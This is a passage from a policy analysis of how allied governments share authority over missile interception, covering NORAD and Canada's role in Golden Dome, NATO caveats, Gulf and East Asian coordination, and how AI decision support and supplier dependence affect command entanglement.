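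Canada has no such role against ballistic missiles. Glen VanHerck, a retired US general who led both NORAD and US Northern Command until 2024, explained in Breaking Defense's *Canada is still interested in Golden Dome* that as NORAD commander he would have had minutes to judge whether a missile threatened North America. To engage it, he would have had to "change hats" and give the order as head of Northern Command. *The Golden Dome and Implications for the North* (Bouffard, Lackenbauer and Charron, 2025) describes the same division, in which NORAD warns and Northern Command decides which missiles to defeat. A Canadian deputy can run NORAD while the commander is away, but an order to launch the interceptors in Alaska would still have to come from US Northern Command.

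Two Canadian decisions produced this split. In August 2004 Canada agreed to let NORAD pass its missile warnings to the US commands responsible for missile defence, as the Department of National Defence announced in *Canada and United States Amend NORAD Agreement* (2004). The following year Canada declined to join the American interceptor system. When the two countries next renewed the NORAD agreement, a National Defence backgrounder (2006) described NORAD's role against missiles as detecting an attack, confirming it and giving warning. Canada therefore helps to produce the warning that may start an engagement, but NORAD "has no say or role to play" in what follows, as Charron writes in *Golden Dome and Canada*.

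Canada has no treaty right to have the United States intercept a missile for it. If a North Korean missile were heading for Vancouver, Canadian officers at NORAD could help establish where it would land, but an American commander would decide whether to fire four or five of the 44 interceptors at it. The commander might well fire, especially if the predicted impact point was uncertain, because Vancouver is less than 200 km from Seattle. Charron expects Canada to gain some protection from being so close to American cities, but calls the idea that US systems cover the country "specious".

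The division also causes trouble when a threat changes form. VanHerck gave the example of a hostile ship, which Northern Command would handle under American authority. If the ship launched a cruise missile, NORAD's authority would apply to the missile. Charron points out a similar difficulty with hypersonic glide vehicles. NORAD has no role in stopping such a vehicle while a ballistic missile carries it up, but the vehicle then glides through the atmosphere, where NORAD does defend against other threats. Software could track the vehicle continuously while the legal authority to shoot at it passed from one command to another.

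The same officer currently commands both NORAD and Northern Command, so the change of authority takes no time. Breaking Defense reported in early 2026 that the Pentagon was considering merging Northern Command with the command for Latin America, and that it was unclear whether NORAD would keep a shared commander. If the posts were separated, two officers would have to talk to each other during an attack to transfer authority.

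### Canada's position on missile defence

Canada has moved closer to missile defence since 2025 without joining Golden Dome. In July 2025 its defence minister, David McGuinty, confirmed that the government had removed "all restrictions on air and missile defence of Canada", according to National Defence's *Minister McGuinty visits NORAD* (2025). James Fergusson, a defence scholar at the University of Manitoba, told a House of Commons committee that the announcement was puzzling, because there had been few restrictions on air defence to lift. The announcement also did not give NORAD authority over ballistic missile intercepts.

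In the House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence's *Evidence* (2026), Jonathan Quinn, the official responsible for continental defence policy, gave a more practical reading of the decision, saying it allowed Canada to consider the full range of capabilities it might need. Those could include interceptors. Canada is already buying destroyers with the Aegis combat system, though Charron notes that the navy intends them mainly for missions abroad. When a member of parliament asked whether official talks on Golden Dome were under way, Quinn replied that Canada tends to call the subject "integrated air and missile defence" and that further contributions were under analysis.

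Prime Minister Mark Carney was more direct in early 2026, saying that Canada would willingly take part if the project served its interests. One obstacle is the price, as President Trump had invited Canada to join for $61 billion, or for free if it became the 51st US state. By mid-2026 Canada had still made no formal commitment, according to SpaceQ's *In Defence of Canada Newsletter*.

In her *Opening Statement to the Senate Committee on National Security, Defence and Veterans* (2025), Peggy Mason, president of the Rideau Institute, a Canadian research and advocacy group, urged Canada to decline the strategic missile defence parts of Golden Dome, as it had declined American missile defence in 1985 and 2005. She wanted Canada to put its effort into NORAD's surveillance and early warning instead. Canada would then have no part in decisions to fire, but its data would still be used in them, because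 NORAD's warnings have been available since 2004 to the commands that launch the interceptors. Better Canadian sensors would make those warnings more useful.

Supporters of joining argue that staying out also has drawbacks. Charron expects that if Canada refused, the United States would put radars and interceptors near the border and violate Canadian airspace when necessary. Canada would then have even less say over intercepts above its territory. Officials in Ottawa had doubts about the current policy before Golden Dome existed. A 2023 defence department note, obtained by the Investigative Journalism Foundation, mentioned a "potential need to review" the policy because of new missile technology. Neither the note nor Charron's argument shows that Canada would gain a vote on each shot by joining. It might gain influence at an earlier stage, over what the system defends and where the interceptors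 go.

Joining Golden Dome through NORAD could also be harder for Canada than it looks. Fergusson told the House of Commons committee in October 2025 that the Pentagon had assigned Golden Dome to US Space Command, which limits what Canada can learn through NORAD's ties to Northern Command. Fergusson expected Canada to get full access only after formally negotiating its participation, so it might have to commit before seeing what it was joining. Pflughoeft reported in *Aerospace America* in 2026 that Space Command, Northern Command and Strategic Command sit on a council that works with the programme's director. The Pentagon has not said publicly which of them would order an interceptor in orbit to fire.

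Relations have since worsened. BNN Bloomberg's *Pentagon criticizes Canada in 'fact sheet' after Hegseth memo* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Pentagon restricted some military cooperation with Canada in a classified memo, then published a fact sheet criticising Canadian defence spending. McGuinty said it was business as usual between the two militaries. Joint warning has continued, which fits a long pattern in which governments can argue for months about the terms of their cooperation without changing the procedures their officers follow.

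### Lending forces to a NATO commander

NATO has 32 members and makes its political decisions by consensus. Its council could not meet and agree during a ten-minute missile flight, so it approves rules of engagement beforehand. Governments then transfer particular ships, aircraft or batteries to the allied commander in Europe, who delegates authority to air commanders. Each government keeps full command of its forces and can take them back.

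Established alliances such as NATO benefit from settling authority in advance, according to *Coalition Air and Missile Defense* (McFeely, Giachinta and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research organisation MITRE. Alliance doctrine already divides strategic, operational and tactical authority, so officers do not have to negotiate it during an attack. The interceptor site at Redzikowo in Poland is a far-reaching example of this division. The United States built and crews the site, which it officially transferred to NATO in November 2024, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome creates a new missile defense bargain with US partners*. An American crew on Polish soil can therefore defend a third country under an allied commander, and Poland has no separate vote on each launch.

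But the alliance is less unified than this example suggests. Charron describes NATO's air and missile defence as many separate activities that depend heavily on national systems and are not yet under one chain of command. A battery remains under national orders unless its government has transferred it to NATO command, even if it uses a NATO track. In peacetime, members also keep some decisions for themselves, such as whether to shoot down a hijacked airliner over their own territory.

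Members can attach national restrictions, often called caveats, to the forces they lend. A government might let its frigate defend NATO territory but forbid it to fire at missiles bound for a country outside the alliance. Restrictions can cover data too. Turkey hosts an American radar at Kürecik that contributes to NATO's missile defence, and its government has insisted that the data stay within the alliance and not go to Israel. A commander therefore needs to know which forces are in range and which of them may fire, and decision software must include the same information. If a programmer left out the frigate's restriction, the software could recommend the ship when it was ideally placed but not allowed to fire.

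NATO can also share data with a non-member without commanding its forces. McFeely and colleagues report that US and NATO systems can pass tracks of Russian aircraft to Patriot batteries in Ukraine over Link 16, a military data link. The batteries can fire on those tracks, but Ukraine gives the order, not a NATO commander.

### American crews on partners' territory

American soldiers have operated a missile defence radar in Israel's Negev desert since 2008 and a THAAD battery at Seongju in South Korea since 2017. The United States also sent a THAAD battery to Israel in October 2024. These crews stay in the US chain of command and follow American rules of engagement, even when a missile is heading for the host country's cities. Israel and South Korea have their own interceptors and decide when to use them, so two national commands may be able to engage the same missile.

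The host's main chance to refuse comes before the equipment arrives. In June 2017 South Korea's new president, Moon Jae-in, suspended the installation of four more THAAD launchers until officials had completed an environmental review. He reversed course after North Korea tested an intercontinental missile the next month. A host can therefore delay or remove a battery, and can set conditions on the use of its land and airspace. Once the battery is working, though, South Korean officials don't have enough time to approve each American launch.

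Under this arrangement, the owner of the interceptor gives the order, but the countries must still decide which of them should shoot. If two commands both fire, they may waste scarce interceptors, and if each waits for the other, they may miss the chance to intercept. Governments can prevent this by dividing targets in advance, perhaps by altitude or region. The rules that divide targets between Israeli and American batteries are secret.

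### Coordination without a common command

The Gulf states rely on coordination through US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American forces in the Middle East. In January 2026 CENTCOM opened a new air and missile defence cell at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. According to its *U.S., Regional Partners Open New Air Defense Operations Cell in Qatar* (2026), American and regional officers there plan exercises, run drills, respond to emergencies and share threat warnings. The cell is part of an air operations centre where 17 nations have representatives. In 2025 US Army forces opened a command post with Qatar and another with Bahrain for planning, coordination and operations.

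The announcement does not give any American officer authority over Qatari or Bahraini interceptors, although the name "command post" suggests shared command. The new cell may still change decisions a good deal. A Bahraini officer who learns from the cell that an American battery is about to engage a missile can save an interceptor, although the order to fire or hold remains Bahrain's. The arrangement also lets partners lend forces for a particular operation. McFeely and colleagues report that after the attack on Israel in April 2024, Lieutenant General Alexus Grynkewich, the US air commander for the region, described using forces "under our tactical control or in a direct support role". Tactical control means directing forces for a specific task, while a unit in direct support helps another force but stays under its own commander.

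Distrust explains much of this caution. The Atlantic Council observes that missile defence cooperation in the Middle East and Asia remains mostly bilateral, partly because neighbours distrust one another and partly because governments do not want to tie national security to a body that depends heavily on Washington. McFeely and colleagues illustrate the resulting data problem with three countries. A and C will each share data with B but not with each other, so B has the best picture of the three. If B is the United States, as it often is in the Gulf, American officers see more than any partner but do not formally command any of them.

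States can reduce the problem by sharing finished tracks instead of raw radar returns. A finished track reveals less about a radar's abilities, so governments are more willing to release it. However, McFeely and colleagues note that raw returns from several radars allow better fusion with fewer duplicate tracks. A partner that receives only the finished track is also less able to check whether the software combined the data correctly, and its officers may have to decide whether to fire based on that track.

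Japan and South Korea are each allied with the United States but not with each other. Since the leaders of all three countries met at Camp David in August 2023, the countries have begun sharing warning data on North Korean launches in real time. None has given up control of its interceptors. Japan can use an American or South Korean warning to find a missile sooner, but Japanese law determines whether a Japanese ship may shoot.

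Japanese law is also unusually explicit about delegation. With the prime minister's approval, the defence minister can order the destruction of a ballistic missile heading for Japan. If there may be no time to get approval, the minister can issue the order in advance, for a set period, under emergency procedures the prime minister has already approved. A missile heading for Guam would instead be an attack on the United States. Under laws passed in 2015, Japan may use force to help a close partner only if the attack threatens Japan's own survival and other conditions are met. A Japanese destroyer could therefore have a good track and a suitable interceptor but still need a political judgement before firing.

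### How governments delegate before a crisis

Japan's standing order is one example of how governments prepare in advance for decisions that take minutes. They start with an agreement on bases or data, which may last for decades. They then assign forces to a commander, approve rules of engagement and name the officers who may apply them. Finally, often only hours or minutes before a shot, they set how freely crews may fire.

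US and NATO air defenders use three settings to control when a crew may fire. Under "weapons hold", a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire at targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything not identified as friendly. Loosening the setting can give crews much more authority without changing the treaty or the rules of engagement. Coalition members also need to know when a partner changes its setting, since their own aircraft may be in the same airspace.

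Delegating authority in advance saves time, but a minister who approves a rule in March cannot know whether an unusual launch in November will be an attack, a test or a satellite launch. Governments deal with this by limiting the delegation to certain areas, dates or types of target, and they can require a commander to seek fresh approval for anything else. A narrower rule preserves more political control, but a missile it doesn't cover may land before anyone can approve an intercept.

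The designers of an AI system can influence decisions that governments believe they have delegated only to officers. According to McFeely and colleagues, before software can recommend a joint response, a coalition must decide who will compile the data, choose the measures for comparing responses, write the algorithms and select the response. If the software gives more weight to protecting large populations than to protecting military bases, it may recommend using a small state's last interceptors to defend a neighbour's capital. The small state's officer can refuse, but whoever chose the weights has already influenced which options the officer sees.

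The same problem can arise when the software changes after a government has approved a rule. When ministers approved "Fire at targets identified as hostile", they may have meant identification by trained operators. If a learned model later makes most of those identifications, the rule still applies, but it relies on a different kind of judgement. Canada may face this question in NORAD. Quinn told parliament that officials there want AI and machine learning to process sensor data and shorten decision times. Governments could treat a major software update as a reason to review the delegation, much as they would review a new commander's powers.

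### One missile seen, tracked and engaged by three states

In this scenario, State A's satellite detects a medium-range missile, State B's radar tracks it, and State C's interceptor can reach it. The table uses the times from the earlier medium-range example, in which the missile lands after about ten minutes. State C has kept command of its battery, and an officer must approve each launch.

| Time after launch | Event | Consent needed | When the state probably gave it |
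|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 min | A's satellite detects the launch and its network alerts B and C | A releases warning data | Years earlier, in a data-sharing agreement |
| 2 min 13 s | B's radar has measured the path and its network sends C a track | B releases data precise enough to fire on | Months or years earlier, in the network's release rules |
| 2 min 13 s to 5 min 10 s | C's officer checks the target and decides | C permits the engagement | Weeks or months earlier in its rules of engagement, then by the officer's order |
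| 5 min 10 s to 8 min 10 s | The interceptor flies, possibly using updates from B | B keeps supplying the track | Under the same release rules |
| 8 min 10 s | Intercept, with debris falling below | The state underneath permits interception overhead | Perhaps in an airspace agreement, perhaps never |

In this sequence, only the officer in State C consents after the launch. States A and B contributed automatically because their governments had agreed to it long before. If C had set its battery to fire unless an officer intervened, C's consent would also have come before the launch.

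The missile's target could change who has to decide. If it is heading for C, the officer can probably act under standing rules for national defence. If it is heading for B, C may need authority to defend an ally. If the target is State A's base on B's territory, C's government may have to decide whether to join a conflict between A and the attacker. The track looks equally good on the screen in all three cases. Lawyers and ministers need to work through the differences beforehand, because three minutes will rarely be enough to identify them, let alone settle them.

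Suppose instead that C has placed the battery under an allied commander. An officer from State A might then give the order, using B's track and C's interceptor. C would have consented when it transferred the battery, subject to any restrictions it attached. Its government could take the battery back the following week, but a minister who objected during the engagement would have to reach the commander before the 5 minute 10 second mark.

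State B could still make a shot that depended on its radar fail by cutting the data at any point in the three minutes after C fires. But B's duty officer might not know that C had fired, or that the radar was guiding an interceptor. B could require its own officer's approval before the network releases any track precise enough to fire on, but waiting for that approval would use part of C's three minutes.

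## Does shared software tie one state's command to another's?

When several states share an intercept, the officer who gives the order may depend on a radar that another government can switch off. A state can therefore hold engagement authority, the right to decide on an intercept, but have little practical freedom to use it. This is the problem of command entanglement. Allies accepted some of this dependence decades before their networks used AI, so the question is how much AI adds to it.

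### A test for command entanglement

Four questions help to separate entanglement from ordinary cooperation:

- Can the state see the raw data behind a recommendation?
- Can its officers understand why the software recommended that action?
- Can they refuse it?
- Can the state still defend itself if its partner cuts the link?

The answers depend on the time available. An officer watching a bomber approach has time to call a radar station and ask what the original returns looked like, but one with three minutes to stop a missile does not, so a right to inspect the data the next morning is of little use. The answers can also differ by threat, since a state might be able to defend itself alone against cruise missiles but not against ballistic ones.

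How freely a state can reject a partner's recommendations depends partly on whether it could defend itself alone. Suppose State C receives launch alerts from State B but tracks missiles with its own radar. If B stopped the alerts, C would lose about a minute of notice, a loss it could tolerate, so it could reject B's recommendations. If C's launchers could fire only with B's tracking data, C's officer could still reject a recommendation, but C's government would hesitate to annoy a partner that could leave its cities undefended.

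### Partners' sensors

The United States and Canada rely on each other's sensors in NORAD. Canada gets its first notice of a missile launch from American satellites. It operates the Canadian part of the North Warning System, a chain of radars stretching from Alaska to Labrador, according to the Government of Canada's *NORAD Authorities and Operations*. General Gregory Guillot, NORAD's commander, told US lawmakers in April 2025 that everything the command does is "interwoven" with Canada. He said that without Canada's radar sites the United States would lose much of its awareness of the northern approaches, Defense One's *How NORAD could be hurt by US-Canada tensions* (2025) reports. Replacing them would require heavy spending on radars, aircraft and warships. Guillot was defending the partnership he runs, but the north is the shortest way in for Russian bombers, which supports his claim.

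Canada is also improving its own surveillance. The North Warning System can detect only what is in its line of sight. NAADSN's *Canada's Arctic Over the Horizon Radar Policy Primer* (2025) explains that a planned Canadian radar will bounce radio waves off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, to detect aircraft far beyond the horizon. In June 2026 Canada awarded the C$2.5 billion contract to BAE Systems Australia, according to Shephard Media's *US, Canada advance with over-the-horizon radar programmes to close NORAD surveillance gaps*. Canada will therefore own a major sensor from a non-American supplier. But radars of this type are usually too imprecise to guide an interceptor, so the new one will help Canada more with detecting threats than with stopping them.

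AI can deepen this dependence in two ways. A state that has recorded few missile launches may have to train its model on a partner's archive. It would then rely on the partner even when it used only its own radar. Losing a data source can also have unpredictable effects. A fusion model trained on American satellite data and Canadian radar data together might perform worse on the radar data alone than older software built for that radar. Engineers can guard against this by training and testing the model with some sources missing, but someone has to request that test before the link fails.

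### One picture for everyone

A coalition often cannot give all its members the same picture. McFeely and colleagues explain that partners who combine their data at the highest level of secrecy get the best picture but cannot show it to everyone who contributed. Combining the data at a lower level produces a poorer picture, and some states may keep better private versions, which could cause confusion in a battle. Their report recommends giving each partner a version tailored to what it is allowed to see.

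Tailoring protects secrets, but it makes recommendations harder to check. A Canadian officer might see an ordinary-looking track marked "hostile" because a secret American sensor had picked up something the Canadian version left out. The officer would have to trust or reject the label without knowing the reason for it. This could already happen with older software, but a learned model makes the problem worse because it may combine hundreds of readings in a way that nobody can summarise in three minutes.

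A shared model also makes an ally's second opinion less useful. Suppose two countries analyse the same event with separate systems, and each wrongly reports an attack in 1 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.01 per cent of cases. If they run the same model on the same data, both will be wrong in 1 per cent of cases, a hundred times as often. Their agreement then looks like confirmation but adds no information. Real systems would fall between these extremes, because different sensors can suffer from the same weather and different models can learn from the same data.

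This problem could grow within NORAD as its air defence software, CBC2, spreads. In 2024 DefenseScoop reported that the US Air Force wanted to extend the CBC2 interface from the air defence sectors to air operations centres and other parts of its command structure. A common interface would reduce the need for training and translation. But if a senior headquarters reviews a sector's judgement using the same interface and fused data, it is less likely to notice an error than if it had a separate source. Officers may also accept the shared picture without enough checking (automation bias), but even careful officers would benefit from independent data.

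### Rules of engagement as numbers

Governments write rules of engagement in words, and programmers have to turn some of those words into numbers. A rule to fire at "hostile" tracks needs a threshold: how likely must it be that the track is hostile? A simple calculation shows why allies may want different answers. Let p be the probability that the object is hostile, M the harm from letting a hostile missile through, and E the harm from shooting down something innocent. Firing does less expected harm than holding fire when:

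p × M > (1 − p) × E, which is the same as p > E / (E + M)

A government that considers a mistaken shot nine times as bad as a missed missile should set its threshold for firing at a 90 per cent chance that a track is hostile. A government under heavy bombardment might consider the two mistakes equally bad and set its threshold at 50 per cent. If a track has a 70 per cent chance of being hostile, the second government would fire and the first would not. A single threshold of 70 per cent for the whole network would suit neither. This calculation omits other important factors, such as how many interceptors remain, but any single threshold includes a judgement about which mistake is worse.

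Older automation also used thresholds, but a minister's adviser could read and dispute them. A learned model can reduce many readings to one score, and retraining can change what that score means. For example, nine in ten tracks with a score of 0.9 might be hostile before an update, and only seven in ten afterwards. The approved threshold is still 0.9, but crews are now firing on weaker evidence. A state that controls its own threshold but not the model may not notice.

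NORAD gives Canada some protection here. Both governments must accept its rules for aircraft and cruise missiles, so Canadian lawyers could insist on reviewing any threshold that CBC2 used. Neither government has published such a threshold, and CBC2 may not have one, since there is little evidence that it uses learned models.

### Automation settings across an alliance

Golden Dome's planned automation setting would affect allies if the same network controlled their launchers. An American officer could then remove the human check on a partner's battery by raising the setting. The partner could prevent this by keeping a separate setting for its own weapons. Canada could ask for a separate setting in NORAD's cruise missile defence, where it shares authority.

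Letting each state set its own approval rules may not preserve much of its influence, however. Suppose eight missiles are heading for a region that two allies defend. State A's batteries fire automatically within five seconds, while State B's officers take 45 seconds to approve each shot. If the shared software assigns each missile to the battery that can fire soonest, it will give nearly all of them to A. B can still veto its own launches, but there will be few of them. B's government may then loosen its controls to keep a role in the defense, even though no ally has told it to.

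Any fast automation would put this pressure on State B, but AI makes it stronger by automating tasks that once needed a person, such as judging an ambiguous track. Allies could reduce the pressure by programming the software to wait for B's approval whenever there was time for a later shot. The network would lose some speed, but B would keep a real part in the decision.

### Suppliers and their governments

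Ukraine's trouble with Starshield in late 2026 is the clearest recent case of outsiders limiting a defence in use. Starshield is the government and military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service, and Ukraine uses it to steer drones that intercept Russian attack drones. TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026) reports that the terminals began losing their connection above about 161 km/h on the night of 13 October, without warning. Russia's jet-powered Shahed drones fly at 300 to 400 km/h, according to Ukraine's military intelligence in Yeni Safak's *Zelenskyy accuses SpaceX of restricting Starshield terminal speeds*. An interceptor slow enough to stay connected could not chase one down.

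Full speed returned on 24 October. President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 12 November that the limit was back, and by the end of the month Ukrainian military sources said it applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*. Even this narrower limit affected air defence. Defence Minister Yevhenii Khmara said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Міноборони працює з американською стороною для зняття обмежень швидкості Starshield* that crews try to hit jet-powered Shaheds over occupied land, before they reach a city.

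The extent of the damage is uncertain. Fakti.bg's *Critical Problem for the Ukrainian Army* reports an unnamed Ukrainian official's claim that failures rose from 10 to 50 to 100 per cent of missions over three days in November. SpaceX denied that anything had changed. Ukraine's air force had put its interception rate at about 80 per cent in early October, but there is no comparable later figure to show how far it fell. Ukrainian operators went back to older radio links, which let them keep fighting with less range and speed.

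Nobody has established who ordered the limit. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the US government controls Starshield. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon had issued no order to restrict it, and President Trump said he had not ordered it either, according to Mediafax's *Ucraina negociază cu SUA eliminarea restricțiilor Starshield*. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the slowdown, while Reuters pointed to the White House. This confusion is itself a problem for a dependent state, which cannot tell whom to persuade without knowing who made the decision.

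Starshield is a communications link, not AI decision support, and Ukraine has no treaty alliance or joint command with the United States. The case therefore shows how much leverage a supplier or its government can have, but not how allies would behave inside NORAD or NATO. But Canada's defence minister, David McGuinty, said Canada was following the issue closely because of NORAD and shared missile defence, according to CityNews' *Canada following Ukraine’s Starshield difficulties ‘very closely’* (2026). He also cited the issue as one reason Canada is building its own satellite network.

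AI makes a customer depend on its supplier for longer. Traditional software usually keeps working, at least for a while, after the supplier stops supporting it. A learned model may need retraining when an adversary introduces a new missile, and if it runs on a commercial cloud, it stops when the supplier closes the account. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a study for Danish policymakers based partly on seven expert interviews, warn about the combination of opaque proprietary models and commercial clouds. A change to a model could also be harder to notice than Ukraine's speed limit. Operators could tell at once that a drone had lost its link, but they might need months of data to learn that a model had become worse at recognising one type of missile.

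Licences can limit understanding as well as access. McFeely and colleagues give the example of AFSIM, a simulation tool provided by the US government that many American defence organisations use to study how weapons and sensors work together. Export rules prevent most partners from receiving the tool or its results. Such a partner might be free to reject an American recommendation but unable to run the simulation that would show whether rejecting it was wise.

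NORAD's software has moved towards American control. In 1996, Canada and the United States signed a memorandum on replacing an earlier air defence system and agreed to split the development cost equally, according to the Government of Canada's *Modernizing NORAD air defence system* (2007). The US Air Force manages the newer system, CBC2, and Canadian operators mainly give feedback on it. According to DefenseScoop, the contractor SAIC both integrates and operates the software. Splitting the cost equally probably gave Canada a stronger claim to an equal say in the older system than giving feedback does in CBC2, though it did not guarantee one.

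### NORAD in November 2026

The US-Canadian dispute of November 2026 was a small test of whether politics could disrupt the joint command. On 20 November the Washington Post reported that a memo from Hegseth restricted cooperation, but the newspaper had not seen the memo, and its exact scope was unclear. The next day the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the guidance "does not impact" NORAD, defence intelligence cooperation or work through NATO, according to the Hindustan Times' *Pentagon moves to restrict US-Canada defense ties amid strained relationship* (2026).

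Canadian officials noticed little change. McGuinty had not seen the memo either, and he said the two militaries were still working "hand in glove" on integrated missile systems and on sending up fighters, according to Arab News' *Canada defense chief sees no change despite reported US military curbs*. US Senator Mike Rounds, whom defence officials had briefed, said the memo contained no major new measures. The tabloid RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth's Secret Canada Military Memo Branded a 'Slap in the Face'* (2026), citing the Canadian Press, reports him as saying American officers would need approval to attend Canadian think-tank events, conferences and social gatherings.

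NORAD may have been exempted because neither country can easily do without it, even during a political quarrel. Guillot's testimony supports this, since cutting Canada off would have left a hole in American air defence. But if Rounds described the memo correctly, it was never meant to affect operations, and the exemption is weak evidence of what would happen in a serious dispute. The Pentagon can also change its guidance without Canada's consent.

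Less visible restrictions could matter more. A partner can gradually reduce what an ally sees without cutting any link. An official from a country in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told the Post that Washington had shared less information over the past year. The official did not mention missile warning, and Outlook India's *Trump Canada 51st State Threat* adds that the official had received no formal notice of a change. RadarOnline also relayed a report that the memo might affect exchange programmes, which place officers in each other's forces. If so, Canada could lose people who know how American software works, even while NORAD operated as before.

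The table applies the test to both countries.

| Question | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| See the raw data? | Yes for radars it runs, but it depends on American release for satellite data | Yes for its own sensors, but it depends on Canada for much of the northern radar coverage |
| Understand the recommendation? | Partly, as a user of American-managed software | More fully, as manager of the software |
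| Refuse it? | Yes for its own aircraft, but it has no say over ballistic missile intercepts | Yes |
| Defend itself if the link is cut? | Partly against aircraft and cruise missiles, not against ballistic missiles | Yes against a few ballistic missiles, but with weaker air defence in the north |

By this test, Canada is more heavily entangled than the United States. The fourth answer is the most serious for Canada. A witness told the House of Commons defence committee that the weapons Canada has or plans to buy for NORAD can deal only with cruise missiles, and saw no clear plan for defence against ballistic or hypersonic ones. Canada's entanglement comes mostly from geography, American satellites and its 2005 decision to stay out of the interceptor system, and almost none of it comes from AI. So far, AI's likely effect is on the second answer, because Canadian officers will find American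 software harder to understand if more of it consists of learned models.

### Lin-Greenberg's argument that AI divides allies

Some scholars expect AI to divide allies. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) argued that it could make fighting together harder. One reason is that some allies will have good military AI and others will not, so the better-equipped states may end up doing most of the work and resenting it. A similar imbalance arose in NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, when many members had few precision-guided weapons and a handful of allies carried out most of the strikes.

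Lin-Greenberg also expected states to be reluctant to share data, because AI systems may need far more raw data than allies usually exchange when sharing intelligence. Governments may fear leaks, as the United States did when it withheld intelligence from South Vietnam. They may also fear that a partner will use the data for its own purposes.

AI could also make joint decisions harder. If it helps allies detect an enemy's movements sooner and helps the enemy attack faster, leaders have to respond faster, but an alliance still needs time to reconcile its members' views. Different levels of trust in the software would make agreement harder. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2018 survey in which 13 per cent of people in Japan said they trusted AI, compared with 21 per cent in Canada, 25 per cent in the United States and 43 per cent in Turkey.

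The evidence for these predictions was limited. Lin-Greenberg based them on theories of alliances and older cases, and presented the article as a framework for later testing. The survey respondents were members of the public, not officers who had trained with a system, and attitudes may have changed a good deal since 2018. None of the examples involves allies using AI to intercept a missile.

### When AI binds and when it divides

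A state without good AI can stay outside the system, as Lin-Greenberg feared, or use a stronger ally's software. NORAD and NATO have taken the second course, since Canada uses CBC2 and NATO has its own version of the American Maven system. The capability gap remains, but the weaker state becomes dependent instead of excluded. A small state can also avoid both outcomes by becoming expert in something its allies need. Lin-Greenberg's example is Estonia, which used its knowledge of cyber warfare to gain an unusually large say in NATO's doctrine on the subject.

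Lin-Greenberg's point about states' reluctance to share data has held up best. Gulf states, for example, still limit what they share with neighbours who face the same Iranian missiles. This reluctance weakens the common picture, but it also limits entanglement, because a state that withholds its radar data usually has to keep its own system for interpreting it and can then check what the coalition tells it.

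The effect on joint decisions depends on what the allies are deciding. An alliance can agree beforehand to shoot down missiles heading for its members, because few governments would object. Agreeing beforehand to bomb the launchers is much harder, because that could widen the war. If an AI system found mobile launchers leaving their base during a crisis, members might have an hour to argue before the launchers disappeared. Lin-Greenberg's argument is stronger for strikes on launchers, and the binding argument is stronger for interception.

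Delegating authority to commanders, the usual remedy for slow decisions, also increases entanglement. Lin-Greenberg describes how NATO dealt with a similar problem in the 1970s. Analysts had thought the Soviet Union and its allies would need 30 days to prepare an invasion, which would give NATO's leaders a week to decide how to respond. By 1978 the estimate had fallen to 14 days, which left four days to decide. NATO responded by giving senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures, improving its communications and holding more exercises. It later considered giving lower-level commanders authority to launch missile interceptors. This kind of delegation prevents deadlock because members give their consent before a crisis.

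AI is therefore most likely to bind allies that already have a standing command, common software and an agreed defensive task, as in NORAD's air defence. AI is more likely to divide loose coalitions, or allies facing a choice that their publics see differently. Both can happen to the same two countries at once. In November 2026, Canadian and American officers ran a joint air defence while their governments argued in public. Software alone does not determine whether a state so closely tied to an ally could stay out of that ally's war, which is the problem of entrapment.

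### Sharing without giving up control

Engineers can reduce entanglement by federating a network, which means linking national systems instead of replacing them with a central one. McFeely and colleagues recommend this for coalition missile defence. Each country keeps its own data and releases only what it has agreed to share. If one part fails, data can take another route and the remaining systems keep working. If countries use different software, one fault or cyberattack is also less likely to disable every system. Federation helps with the last question of the test, because a national system that can work alone keeps running when a partner disconnects.

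Federation does not, however, give a state sensors it lacks. If a federated network failed, a country with no long-range radar would still have working software but little data to feed into it. Evidence from combat is also limited. NATO's best precedent is the Afghan Mission Network, which let forces from more than three dozen countries exchange information in Afghanistan, but operations there required allies to share reports and locations, not tracks precise enough to guide an interceptor. The network became the basis for a wider programme of common standards. An official quoted by AFCEA, a US-based association for military communications, says 43 nations and affiliates now work on those standards, including rules on who controls shared data.

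Lin-Greenberg suggested a cryptographic method, secure multiparty computation, that could partly address the fear of revealing secrets. It lets several parties calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. In a simple version, three states want to average their estimates of a missile's height. Each splits its estimate into three random-looking parts that add up to the original, keeps one and sends one to each partner. Each state then adds up the parts it holds and announces only that sum. The three sums add up to the total of the estimates, and dividing by three gives the average without any state learning another's estimate.

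This would make governments more willing to contribute. It would also make recommendations harder to check, because the method is designed to hide the raw data. A state would have to trust that its partners had entered accurate numbers. Running a large learned model this way takes far more computation than averaging three numbers, so the method is better suited to planning and intelligence than to an engagement that lasts minutes.

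National control of the decision layer is more practical during an attack. Allies would share tracks, but each would use its own software to decide what to recommend and would set its own thresholds. Canada could accept American data on a cruise missile and apply Canadian rules to it. The main drawback is poor coordination, but a thin common layer could help by recording which country has taken which target. McFeely and colleagues propose something similar, in which national systems carry out the tasks and a loosely connected coalition system keeps track of them.

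States could also insist on models they can replace. The supplier would have to use standard data formats, and the state would need its own test data and preferably a second model running alongside the first. *The Sovereignty Trap and Other Lessons* (Kennedy, Botting and Kucik, 2026) summarises a private discussion in Washington. Participants praised the ability to switch providers without losing access to the wider network, and warned that countries trying to build everything themselves could waste a decade. The participants were anonymous, came partly from government and industry, and discussed AI in general, so their views are a useful argument but weak evidence about missile defence.

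Ukraine's experience suggests that a second supplier protects a state only if it can handle the most demanding tasks. Ukraine already used OneWeb, a European-owned satellite service, but Mediafax reports that OneWeb could not yet provide the links that fast military drones need. A state has to find out before a crisis whether a replacement can do what it needs. Smaller states often decide against running a spare system because it is expensive and they may never need it.

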